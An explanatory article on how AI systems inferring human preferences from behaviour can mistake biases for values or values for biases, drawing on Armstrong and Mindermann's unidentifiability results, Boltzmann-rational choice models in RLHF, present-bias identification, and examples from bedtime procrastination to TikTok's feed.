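# Mistaking biases for values and values for biases when AI infers human preferences

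## What are the two errors?

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from their choices, statements or ratings. Recommendation systems do it when they use a viewing history to guess what to show next, and many proposals for making artificial intelligence (AI) serve human interests depend on it. Much of people's behaviour serves their values, but some of it comes from impulses, habits and misjudgements that work against those values. A system that learns from behaviour has to separate the two, and it can mistake either one for the other.

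A person means to go to sleep at eleven but is still watching short videos at half past midnight. One system treats the extra ninety minutes as evidence that the person wants more videos, and queues them. Another treats the wish to stay up as a lapse and locks the app. Either system may be wrong, because people stay up for different reasons.

Sleep researchers call this habit bedtime procrastination. *Why we postpone sleep* (Suh, 2026) describes a study by Kok and colleagues that followed college students with daily diaries and activity monitors. The students went to bed later than they intended on 54% of nights, and a late night roughly doubled the odds of sleepiness the next day. Their most common reason was losing track of time (32.6%), followed by wanting "me" time (20%). *The Explanations People Give for Going to Bed Late* (Nauts et al., 2019) found a similar split in interviews with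 17 habitual procrastinators. Some deliberately put off bed because they felt they deserved time for themselves, some were absorbed and forgot the time, and some stayed up because they thought it would help them fall asleep. Viewing data alone might look the same in all three cases. Even the people who wanted time for themselves were breaking their own plan, so it is debatable whether their mistake was making the plan or breaking it.

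Both readings have real counterparts. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, a European Commission notice of 6 November 2026, describes a video feed that recommends more of a type of content the more a user interacts with it, including content about sadness or body image. The "Not interested" button may fail to change the recommendations because the algorithm puts viewing time above users' explicit preferences, according to Qazinform's *TikTok accused of trapping users in harmful content loops* (2026). The finding is preliminary, and TikTok calls it "fundamentally inaccurate" in Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. A legal settlement with the state of Alabama reflects the opposite reading by restricting children's access to TikTok between midnight and 6 a.m., as Digital Trends' *TikTok agrees to daily usage limits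 for teens* (2026) reports. That rule treats every late session as something to prevent, whatever the reason for it, but it covers only minors, for whom overriding a choice is easier to justify than for adults.

The table sets what a disposition (here, the tendency to stay up watching) really is against how a system reads it.

| | The system reads it as a value | The system reads it as a bias |
|---|---|---|
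| It really is a value | Correct: the system helps the person have their late hour | **Dismissed value**: the system ignores or blocks an hour the person wanted |
| It really is a bias | **False value**: the system supplies more of what keeps the person from sleep they wanted | Correct: the system helps the person get to bed |

A bias here is a systematic way in which a person's behaviour fails to serve their own values. The first error, the false value, is mistaking a bias for a value. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans’ values and irrationalities*, warn that a system trained on human behaviour may mistake irrationalities for values and then optimise for them. The second error, the dismissed value, is mistaking a value for a bias. It is closer to an old worry about paternalism, which means overriding or steering someone's choice for their own good.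 But a paternalist can be right about what is good for the person, while a system that has dismissed a real value is wrong about it.

### Values, planners and behaviour

Researchers who treat the problem formally split a person into two parts. The reward function is a stand-in for the person's values, and scores outcomes or actions by how much the person wants them. The planner is whatever turns those values into behaviour, including all of the person's biases and limits. Together they produce the policy, the full description of what the person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write this as

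p(R) = π

where the planner p takes in a reward function R and gives out a policy π. In their set-up R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state of the world, and π names one action for each state.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and a machine searches for behaviour that scores well on it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes behaviour and infers the reward function. The midnight viewer's behaviour has at least two possible explanations. One is that R is higher for another video than for sleep, and p is perfectly competent. The other is that R is higher for sleep, but p has present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and rewards and so depart from one's earlier plans. Both pairs produce the same π, which is to keep watching. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this ambiguity is general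 and that more observation does not remove it. Choosing between the pairs requires what they call a normative assumption, a premise about what people value or what counts as rational that behaviour alone cannot supply.

The usual methods assume that people act optimally, or optimally apart from some random noise. Random slips are fairly harmless because they go in all directions and tend to cancel out as the data accumulate. A bias pushes the same way every time, so a method that allows only for random slips would infer that someone who stays up past their intended bedtime most nights wants to be up late.

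Regret measures what a wrong reading costs. It is the gap between the best result achievable by a person's true values and the result they obtained:

Regret(π, R) = V\*(R) − V(π, R)

Here R is the person's true reward function, V\* is the value of the best possible policy under it, and V is the value of the policy the system followed. Suppose sleep is worth 5 to a viewer and the videos are worth 2. A feed that keeps this viewer awake causes a regret of 3. If the videos are instead worth 5 and sleep 2, an app that locks at midnight also causes a regret of 3. The two regrets are equal only because this invented example swaps the same two numbers.

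This scheme is a simplification. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a common approach to alignment that rests on four theses. One is that people approximately maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and that a reward function can represent those preferences. The paper questions whether preferences capture the full content of human values. If that doubt is right, a system could avoid both errors and still miss part of what people value. However, the two errors are easiest to state in the simplified picture, and most of the formal work on them uses it.

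### Noise, error, bias, prejudice and preference

"Mistake" can mean several things. Stuart Armstrong tries to distinguish them in *Goal completion*, a series of posts that uses a simplified rocket example. A pilot chooses an acceleration each turn and has to bring the rocket to rest at a space station as quickly as possible. Accelerations of +2 or −2 make the passenger uncomfortable. A machine is given part of the goal and has to infer the rest from the pilot's behavior.

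In the *Goal completion* post on noise and bias, the engine has a fault: 5% of the time it delivers one unit less than the pilot asked for. With a sound engine, the best plan from a certain position would be to speed up by +1 for three more turns and then brake. With the faulty engine the pilot should start braking at once, because some of the braking may fail. The pilot speeds up by +1 anyway. Armstrong's terms give the machine several ways to classify behaviour of this kind:

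- Noise: the pilot selects the right action and something else comes out. This cannot explain the +1, since the fault only ever weakens an acceleration.
- Error: the pilot selects the wrong action, entering +1 while meaning −1.
- Bias: the pilot follows the wrong plan. An overconfident pilot flies as though the engine never failed.
- Prejudice: the pilot has a preference that they would disown if someone pointed it out. Armstrong imagines a pilot who unknowingly presses harder on the accelerator when Wagner is playing.
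- Known prejudice: the pilot knows about the tendency and cannot correct it.
- Preference: the pilot wants what the action brings. Perhaps they do not want to dock at all.

One reader of the post offered a further explanation that doesn't involve overconfidence. Perhaps the pilot dislikes −2 only mildly. Suppose a turn with −2 carries a penalty of 10 and any other turn a penalty of 1. Speeding up saves a turn, which avoids a penalty of 1, but risks a hard brake, which adds 9 more than a gentle one. Speeding up makes sense as long as the chance of needing the hard brake is below one in nine, or about 11%. If the penalty for a hard brake is only 4, that threshold rises to one in three. A machine that overestimated the pilot's dislike of hard braking would wrongly infer a bias, and by correcting it would override a real preference.

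The same scheme applies to the midnight viewer. If the app plays another clip after the viewer has pressed stop, that is noise. A mistaken tap is an error. A viewer who always believes that one more video will take two minutes has a bias in Armstrong's narrow sense, and one who hates the habit but cannot break it has a known prejudice. The table uses "bias" more broadly, to cover all systematic cases, including prejudices, but not noise or one-off errors. Armstrong admits that the boundaries are not sharp, especially when the machine has observed only a few flights. Tests that might sharpen them need more than a single observed choice.

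### How much complexity to allow

Armstrong also describes a trade-off that links the two errors. In *Goal completion*'s rocket model, the reward function is a weighted sum of features. A feature is anything about a state or action that might matter, such as being docked, using up a turn or accelerating by 2, and its weight is how much the person cares about it. The more features a model has, the more complex the inferred preferences are.

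Suppose the pilot brakes with two turns of −1 where a single −2 would have done. A model with three features (the station, the time taken, a dislike of +2) can explain this as an engine fault, in which the pilot asked for −2 and got −1. This happens 5% of the time. A model with a fourth feature, a dislike of −2, can explain the braking without a fault. Statisticians commonly favour the simpler of two models that fit, and Armstrong notes that the three-feature model could still be preferred after being penalised for relying on a 5% event. But in this example the pilot really does dislike −2, so the preference for simplicity leads to a dismissed value.

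The machine could instead build its reward function from any number of features. With a separate feature for every combination of state and action (50,000 in a reduced version of the rocket world), it could reproduce the pilot's behaviour exactly. It would do so by treating every quirk of the pilot's flying, including overconfidence, as something the pilot wanted. Armstrong expects such a reward function to be badly overfitted and to go wrong in situations unlike those the machine learned from.

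This creates a trade-off. If the machine allows for too much complexity in human preferences, it labels biases and prejudices as preferences, but if it allows for too little, it ignores genuine preferences. Setting the right number of features does not solve the problem by itself, because a model can still include features that are irrelevant to the case, such as the pilot's real fondness for chocolate when the task is docking.

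Armstrong proposes estimating the combined complexity of preferences and biases, then using some other method to tell them apart. He thinks the combined complexity is probably easier to estimate than that of the true preferences alone, which may vary more from person to person. As he acknowledges, the proposal helps only if such a method exists.

### Imitating people and doing better than they do

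A system has to tell biases from values if its job is to do better than the humans it learns from, but not if it only copies them. A reader of the *Goal completion* series asked how a machine should interpret human pilots who spend ten turns on a paper checklist before they start moving. A machine that copies the pilots will also sit still for ten turns. That is wasteful, but no worse than what the pilots do, and the machine never has to determine whether the delay mattered to anyone. A machine meant to fly better than the pilots has to determine whether the checklist is a limitation of human hands or reflects a degree of caution that the passengers want.

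The alignment researcher Paul Christiano treats this as the central problem of the subject. He considers a system that observes what its user says and does, infers the user's preferences, and then tries to improve the world according to them. To isolate the difficulty, he removes the practical obstacles by assuming unlimited computing power and access to the complete human policy, a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy goal inference problem" is to extract from that table any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. The problem is easy only in the sense that nothing remains to be observed or predicted, and Christiano judged it to be wide open.

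Christiano starts from the usual standard that a more accurate model is better. That standard suits imitation, but a perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces the person's mistakes too. To improve on the person's choices, a system needs an explicit model of those mistakes, which identifies the parts of the person's policy to discard and, by implication, the parts to keep. Christiano therefore calls the model of mistakes "the main affair". It determines whether each disposition goes in the left-hand or right-hand column of the table.

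Researchers infer reward functions in large part so that AI systems can do better than people. Armstrong and Mindermann say researchers prefer this to copying a person's policy when the system must outperform humans, transfer to new environments or be interpretable. A copied policy gives little guidance in a situation the person never faced.

Christiano grants that simple models of error are good enough in narrow domains. Someone driving from one place to another behaves roughly rationally, and random noise accounts for most of the rest. He doubts that such models are good enough for designing a city or running a company. Human decisions come from a complicated mix of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, but reproductive success is not what people want. Describing how people depart from their goals may be no easier than describing everything they do. He also allows that cognitive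 science might show that the question of what people want is not well defined, in which case some dispositions would have no true row in the table.

A system also cannot learn the model of mistakes by making predictions and checking them, because accurate predictions don't show which behaviours are mistakes. Predictive accuracy can even favour the wrong answer. *Goal-directedness*, a post on how to tell what an agent is aiming at, gives the example of a wasp that flies into a trap baited with sugar water. The hypothesis that the wasp wants sugar explains its behaviour reasonably well, but the hypothesis that it wants to be in the trap explains it better.

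## Why does behaviour alone not show which reading is right?

Armstrong and Mindermann prove their result in the best case for the system, where it already knows a person's complete policy π. A pair (p, R) is compatible with this policy if p(R) = π, and the system has to choose among the compatible pairs.

Their first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it is given. The midnight viewer might value sleep, or videos, or neither, and in each case some planner produces the same behaviour. The theorem also states that for any planner that can produce π, some reward function makes it do so. A system that starts with the wrong planner can therefore still find a reward function that fits the data perfectly, and nothing in the data will reveal the mistake.

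Armstrong illustrates this with an agent whose whole program the observer can read. The agent presses button A, switches to button B when an outsider presses a third button, and switches back if the outsider presses the third button again. The program is the same under three different readings. The agent may want to press A, with the third button working like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press B, with the third button freeing it from a constraint. Or the third button may change which of the two it enjoys pressing.

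Some ambiguity about rewards remains even when an agent acts optimally. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh separate the ambiguity that experiments can remove from the ambiguity they cannot. For example, no experiment can detect whether every reward has been doubled, because the best behaviour stays the same, but this is harmless because the person's ranking of outcomes also stays the same. Other ambiguities disappear once the observer has watched the agent in enough different environments. The ambiguity about irrational agents is more serious because it can reverse the ranking of outcomes, and new environments need not remove it, since π already contains the person's response to all of them.

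### How much a system can lose

If every reward function remains possible, a system may act on a badly wrong one. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied machines whose reward signal may be false. They showed that whatever policy such a machine follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret any policy could incur. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that not knowing the reward function amounts to receiving a possibly false signal, so the same bound applies.

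The proof pairs each reward function R with its negative, −R. Let M and m be the highest and lowest total rewards that any policy can achieve under R, and let V be the total that the system's policy achieves. The system's regret under R is M − V. Under −R every total changes sign, so the best achievable total is −m, the system gets −V, and its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. Choosing the R with the largest gap between M and m gives the bound.

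In the bedtime example, sleep is worth 5 and the videos 2 to the first viewer, and −5 and −2 to the mirror-image viewer. A system that always secures sleep has a regret of 0 a night with the first viewer and 3 with the second. A system that alternates between sleep and videos has an average regret of 1.5 with either viewer, which is half the maximum, and no policy can guarantee less. This is a worst case, and a system with sensible assumptions might usually do much better, but it could not get those assumptions from the viewer's behaviour.

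Reasoning with probabilities does not avoid the problem. To calculate how likely a policy is under a given reward function, a system has to average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The last term is the probability of each planner before any observation, and without it the sum is undefined. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's is–ought problem, because a description of what a person does never implies what ought to happen for them without a further premise.

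### The two errors at their limits

Some compatible pairs are so extreme that Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. One combines a greedy planner, which always picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The planner therefore always picks the person's actual action and reproduces π exactly. On this reading the person is perfectly rational and every bias is a value, so the viewer wanted both to plan an early night and to break the plan.

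Another degenerate pair combines the planner from the one-line proof, which returns π whatever the reward, with a reward function that is zero everywhere. On this reading, the person wants nothing and acts only by reflex. This is the extreme case of the second error, because the system dismisses every value the person has. The behaviour isn't strictly mistaken, since a zero reward function makes no action better than any other, but a system that accepts this reading has no reason to leave the person any of their choices.

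Negating both the planner and the reward in a pair also leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that responds to R as p would respond to −R. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R). Negating the greedy pair describes someone who always takes the available action they value least. Negating the true pair describes someone who wants the opposite of everything the person really wants and is systematically bad at getting it. A system that accepted this second description would predict the person's behaviour perfectly while working against everything they want.

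### Why a preference for simple explanations does not exclude them

These readings look contrived, and the usual remedy for contrived explanations is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. Their argument runs as follows:

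1. Any compatible pair generates the policy, since one only has to apply p to R. A program for the pair is therefore almost a program for π, and no compatible pair can be much simpler than π itself.
2. A program for π needs only a few more instructions to become a degenerate pair. One version adds a zero. The greedy version adds a loop that compares actions and a rule that scores 1 for a match with π.
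3. The degenerate pairs are therefore within a small constant of the simplest compatible pair.

Flipping the signs of the true pair also takes only a few instructions, so complexity does not distinguish a person's reward function from its opposite.

The size of the "small constant" depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is the single character 0 and every other pair is very long. The theorems therefore apply to "reasonable" languages, in which the basic operations above are short. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones does not help, because the pair with the zero reward function takes about as long to run as the policy does. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function does not help either, because one of the two is trivial in each degenerate pair. Rohin Shah, introducing a repost of Armstrong's version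 of the argument, cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity, and finds it suggestive but not conclusive about the other complexity penalties that machine-learning engineers use.

This much is proved, but it is a conjecture that a reasonable account of a person is more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann describe their arguments for it as mostly qualitative. They argue that a reasonable account has to specify the size of every bias in every situation and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to distort what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to settle questions on which human judges disagree. They add that centuries of work on rationality have produced no simple recipe for extracting such an account from behaviour.

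These arguments show that a reasonable account is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too. The account's length matters only in comparison with the shortest program that generates the behaviour, and that program might work through the person's real values and biases. In that case, Occam's razor would favour the true pair. But the true pair would be shorter than the degenerate pairs and its own mirror image by at most a few instructions, and a different choice of programming language could reverse the order.

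Armstrong argues that excluding any particular reward function is easy, but that a great many others remain, many of them simpler than the right one. This was a reply to a reader of Armstrong's post who thought a little common sense would be enough. The reader had picked up a kitchen knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves, and took this to rule out the flipped reward function, on which they wanted the stabbing. That inference also depends on the premise that people would rather not be stabbed, which is safe but doesn't come from the behaviour.

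### The chocolate auction

*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) gives a less extreme case. A person bids for chocolate in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, so bidders have a reason to bid what the chocolate is worth to them. This person values their favourite kind at €40 and the other at €30. Before each sale, the auctioneer mentions an irrelevant number, 60 or 0, and describes milk chocolate as "sweet" or dark chocolate as "sour".

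One possible bidder prefers milk chocolate and has anchoring bias, a tendency for irrelevant numbers to pull estimates towards them. Hearing 60 raises the bid by €10, and hearing 0 lowers it by €10. A second bidder also prefers milk chocolate but has no bias. This person enjoys naming prices close to numbers they have just heard, and the enjoyment is worth €10 to them. A third prefers dark chocolate and has anchoring bias plus a second bias, in which the word "sweet" raises the bid by €10 and "sour" lowers it by €10.

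| Announcement | Prefers milk, anchored | Prefers milk, enjoys recent numbers | Prefers dark, anchored and swayed by words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, sweet (milk) | 40 + 10 = €50 | 40 + 10 = €50 | 30 + 10 + 10 = €50 |
| 0, sweet (milk) | 40 − 10 = €30 | 40 − 10 = €30 | 30 − 10 + 10 = €30 |
| 60, sour (dark) | 30 + 10 = €40 | 30 + 10 = €40 | 40 + 10 − 10 = €40 |
| 0, sour (dark) | 30 − 10 = €20 | 30 − 10 = €20 | 40 − 10 − 10 = €20 |

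The bids match in every row. Six different bidders could make them, because the effect of the number can be a bias or a pleasure, and the difference between milk and dark can come from a taste for milk, a bias about words, or a real enjoyment of the words. Identifying the right bidder takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information that the bids do not contain. A system that picks the wrong one may buy milk chocolate for the third bidder, who values it €10 less than dark, or hide the numbers from the second bidder to prevent anchoring, which takes away something they enjoy.

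An obvious experiment is to let the bidder choose the number. Someone who enjoys matching numbers should ask for 0, to have the pleasure of naming a low price. Someone who knows they are prone to anchoring should ask for their own valuation, 30 or 40, to cancel the effect, and someone unaware of it might pick at random. Suppose the bidder asks for 40. The account based on enjoyment can still fit if it adds a second pleasure, that of naming one's true valuation when invited to. *Toy model* attributes the impression that this is special pleading to what people already assume about one another, namely that people want money and are fairly good at pursuing it, and that they either recognise anchoring or think the number irrelevant. Without such assumptions, the experiment only adds another row to the table for every surviving account to fit.

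An assumption about how the person's mind works can distinguish a bias from a preference. In *Anchoring vs taste a model*, an agent prices a chocolate bar at £1 or £3. In one scenario, the price depends on an anchor that affects the agent's pricing process but isn't part of the question the agent is considering. In the other, it depends on whether the bar contains nuts, which is part of the question. The price difference is the same in both, and even someone who can see the agent's inner workings needs an explicit normative assumption to call the anchor a bias and the nuts a preference.

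### Parking fines and present bias

Economists run into the same difficulty with a much narrower set of possible planners. In their standard model of present bias, a person gives full weight to what happens today and a weight of βδᵗ to what happens t days from now, where δ measures ordinary patience and a β below 1 represents present bias. Someone who pays a fine at the last minute may be present-biased, but waiting for an easy day can also be sensible if paying is more of a nuisance on some days than on others.

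*Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) describes two drivers who have thirty days to pay a parking fine. One has no present bias, while the other is present-biased (β = 0.8), knows it, and faces a different distribution of daily costs. Their chances of paying differ by less than 0.5% on every day, and if the fine is still unpaid on the last day, each has just over a 73% chance of paying it then.

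The general result assumes an analyst who knows the exact probability that the person completes the task on each day, given that they have not already done so. The payoff from completing it varies from day to day according to a fixed distribution that the analyst cannot see. The model then implies that the probability of completion never falls as the deadline approaches. Heidhues and Strack prove the converse for people who foresee their own present bias fully or not at all. For any β and δ, and any sequence of probabilities between 0 and 1 that never falls, some distribution of payoffs generates exactly that sequence. The analyst therefore cannot learn anything about β or δ from the completion dates alone.

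To estimate present bias, an analyst has to assume a shape for the distribution of payoffs, and that assumption can determine the estimate. In one example, the person has no present bias (β = 1), and the analyst knows δ and the true mean and variance of the payoffs. Four standard but wrong shapes still give estimates of β between 0.56 and 0.82, and some of them fit the data almost perfectly. An adviser who trusted these estimates would diagnose a bias in someone who was sensibly waiting for a convenient day.

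Richer data can help show which reading is right. An analyst could ask people at each stage what they would pay to keep the task open or, with a tax return, to have someone else file it at once. When waiting is valuable only because an easier day may come, its value drops quickly as the days run out. For a present-biased person, it drops more slowly. This method takes a lot of data. In the same example, five periods leave every β from 0.82 to 1.28 possible even if the analyst knows δ. Twenty periods are enough to estimate β precisely, but only if δ is known. Within this model, someone who pays to restrict their own future options must be time-inconsistent, and contracts that pay according to a person's later behaviour can show whether that person predicts it correctly.

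Heidhues and Strack warn against reading too much into the result. It concerns data on when people finish tasks, and present bias may still be why many of them finish late. Extra deadlines seem to do little to help identify the bias. Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2023), in *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting*, simulated fines whose penalties grew after days 20, 40 and 60. After they adjusted the assumed costs, a β of 0.8 and a β of 1 gave patterns that differed in principle but were too close to separate in practice. Other kinds of choice data can have the same weakness. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) notes that three models of imperfect choice remain ambiguous even when the analyst sees a person choose from every possible menu.

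Even knowing the exact form of the bias may not be enough to show which reading is right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider a person who divides the value of anything t steps away by 1 + t. Before discounting, buying a gym membership is worth −1, exercising one step later is worth −16, and the benefit one step after that is worth 30. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so a person who does not foresee a change of mind buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home without exercising.

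Suppose a second customer gets 1 from the purchase itself, and exercise costs them 1.5 and brings a benefit of 1. At the gym, exercising is worth −1.5 + 1/2 = −1 to them too, so they also buy and go home. If rewards count equally whenever they come, the first customer does best by exercising, for a total of 13, and the second by going home, for a total of 1 instead of 0.5. An observer who knows exactly how both customers discount the future still cannot tell from their behaviour which one to encourage to exercise. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly all environments of limited length, a reward function has counterparts that produce the same biased behaviour but call for different advice.

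### How people manage it

People seem to recognise each other's mistakes fairly easily. A friend can often tell whether someone stayed up because they wanted to or because they lost track of time, and other friends will usually agree. If the theorems are right, it may seem puzzling that anyone can do this.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorems apply to people too. Since people do reach similar verdicts, they must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they did not learn from observation. These are normative assumptions, and they are hard to notice because everyone nearby makes them too. *Three anchorings* notes that almost everyone calls it a bias when an irrelevant number changes a price, and that no one argues that people value naming prices close to numbers they have heard. Paying less to a rude shopkeeper is similar, in that changing one detail changes the price, but the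 post predicts more disagreement about whether that is a bias.

This reply explains the agreement, but it does not show that the agreed verdicts are correct. It does suggest writing down the shared assumptions and giving them to the system. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few will be enough for the system to learn the rest from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tries out one candidate, the assumption that the person's planner is close to optimal.

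A system could also learn from books and conversations which acts people call mistakes. But treating those judgements as correct would itself be a normative assumption, and a doubtful one where the judgements vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite one study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one option.

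## How do impulses and mistakes get read as things people want?

The usual assumption that people choose well apart from random noise has a standard mathematical form. Researchers call it Boltzmann rationality, after a formula from physics in which the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its reward:

P(a) = exp(α·R(a)) / Σ exp(α·R(b))

R(a) is the reward of option a, the sum runs over every available option b, and α is the rationality parameter, which sets how consistently the person picks the better options. At α = 0 the person chooses at random, and as α grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. *Human irrationality* (2021) calls this the most popular model of noisy choice in reward inference. The model also underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model on people's judgements about which of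 two answers is better.

If sleep is worth 5 to the viewer, the videos are worth 2, and α is 1, the formula predicts a late night 1/(1 + e³) of the time, or about 5%. If the viewer does stay up that often, a system that observes 5 late nights in 100 and runs the formula backwards estimates that sleep is worth ln(95/5) ≈ 2.9 more than the videos, close to the true figure of 3. But if present bias keeps the same viewer up on 80 nights in 100, the estimate becomes ln(20/80) ≈ −1.4, and the system infers that the viewer prefers the videos. Even for the students in Kok and colleagues' diary study, who were late to bed on 54% of nights, the system would infer a slight preference for staying up.

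More data only increases the system's confidence in the wrong answer. Changing α does not help either. Halving it doubles the estimate to −2.8, because a less consistent person would need a stronger preference for videos to stay up so often. With two options and any α above zero, the formula gives the option the person values more a probability above one half, so the system must infer that they prefer whatever they do on most nights.

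*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies the formula by deriving it from the assumptions that a person settles for good-enough options and that their choices fall short of the best by some average amount. Many patterns of choice fit that description. The formula gives the one with maximum entropy, so it adds no further assumptions about which mistakes the person makes. That is a sensible default for someone who knows nothing about the mistakes, but it leaves out biases, which are patterns in the mistakes.

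Researchers have tried adjusting α to suit the person or the situation. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) simulated people with various biases, such as excessive optimism, and compared a fixed α with one fitted to each person. Fitting α helped, but the fitted formula could not always represent systematically biased behaviour. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes lowering α wherever biases are likely to distort a rater's judgement, so that those ratings count for less. This requires knowing where the biases are. If the guess is wrong, the system discounts ratings that expressed what the person wanted.

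A low α also does not indicate the direction of a mistake. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* gives the example of a graduate student who loses sleep working towards a deadline and then misses it. Most people would say the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner. If the mistake is only noise, the student could equally have overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) concludes more generally that if the formula cannot explain people's behaviour when researchers already know the reward, nobody can use it to infer the right reward from behaviour alone.

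Ratings can also reflect people's biases instead of what they want. According to *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), RLHF assumes that raters choose rationally and in line with their long-term objectives, although anchoring, framing and the order of the options can sway them.

### Alice's nine days

Steinhardt and Evans describe a case in which this assumption leads to a confident mistake. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, which has a utility of -1, or relax, which has a utility of 0. If she works, she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. After the ninth day she can no longer earn the reward. Alice relaxes for eight days and works on the last. An observer who knows the utility of working has to infer R, which represents how much she cares about the task.

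Someone who cares can behave this way because of hyperbolic discounting, a form of present bias. Suppose R is 2.5 and arrives the day after the work, and Alice divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + d. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her. Working tomorrow seems better, at −1/2 + 2.5/3 ≈ 0.33, so she waits. She makes the same calculation each morning and keeps waiting until the ninth day, when she can't wait any longer and works because 0.25 is better than nothing. Without discounting, the task would be worth about 1.5 on any day, and because of the small penalty for delay, she would do best to start at once.

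Steinhardt and Evans compared two models of Alice. The first assumes that she chooses optimally apart from Boltzmann noise. The second allows that she may be a hyperbolic discounter, and estimates the strength of her discounting together with R and the noise. An optimal person would do this task on the first day or never, so in the first model each day of relaxing is either a slip or a sign that the reward is worth less to Alice than the effort. Several slips in a row are improbable, so after six days the first model assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. The second model never assigns a high probability to that.

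When Alice finally does the work, the first model can explain the whole sequence only as very noisy behaviour. Such behaviour reveals little about what a person wants, so the estimate of R returns to roughly where it was before the first day, even though doing the work showed that she cared.

On the sixth day, a system using the first model would make both errors at once. It would wrongly treat relaxing as something Alice wants, and it would miss the value she places on the finished paper, which the relaxing was obstructing. Strictly speaking, the system infers that she has no wish to finish and treats her acting on that wish as noise, rather than classifying the wish as a bias, but the result for Alice is the same.

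The bedtime calculation shows why the two errors occur together. A choice between two options reveals only the difference in their values, so an estimate that moves from 3 to −1.4 overstates the value of the videos and understates the value of sleep, each relative to the other. This makes it harder to say which error is worse, because a system that adopts a bias as a goal will usually also neglect any value the bias interferes with.

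Allowing for discounting prevents the false confidence, but it doesn't prove that Alice cares. Heidhues and Strack's result on completion times means that an observer couldn't prove it from the dates alone.

False beliefs can mislead a system in the same way. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who walks to a café and finds it closed. A system that assumes people know all relevant facts would infer that they wanted a walk. Someone who keeps forgetting their passwords might appear to want to reset them. If a system wrongly treats a person as able to do something, it may infer that they strongly prefer not to do it.

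The model that best predicts a person's behavior can be wrong about what they want. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but small errors in its account of the plan might bring its accuracy below 99%, and the wrong model would then predict better. If a shortcut to the goal appeared, the mistake would show, because the wrong model would predict that the person keeps doing the boring task.

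### Temptation and false beliefs

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman built a system that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. They tested it on simulated diners who walk through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a nearby donut shop can be tempting even if a vegetarian café is worth more overall.

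One diner is a naive hyperbolic discounter, who does not foresee giving in to temptation. This diner takes the shortest route to the café, comes to a donut shop on the way and goes in. A sophisticated diner with similar preferences foresees giving in and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

The system infers from the naive diner's walk that either the behaviour is very noisy or the diner is naive. If the diner is naive, the café must be worth more to them than the donuts, or they would not have set out for it. But it can't be worth much more, or they would have walked past the donut shop. With a suitable model of the bias, the lapse helps to narrow down what the diner values. If the system is also unsure what the diners know, another possible explanation for the longer route is that the diner was heading for a noodle shop along the way, not knowing it was closed.

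In another test, a diner visited the donut shop on two outings and the café on one. A model that doesn't allow for time inconsistency infers that the diner prefers donuts and treats the café visit as noise. The fuller model, which does, put the probability that the diner preferred the café at 0.59. That figure rose when the researchers assumed high noise was less likely, so it depends partly on their starting assumptions.

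Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 participants had already seen the diner choose the café twice. They rated explanations highest when these said the diner gave in to temptation or, for the longer route, avoided it. In the second, 71 participants who had not seen those earlier choices wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the three kinds of explanation they gave most often were also the system's top three.

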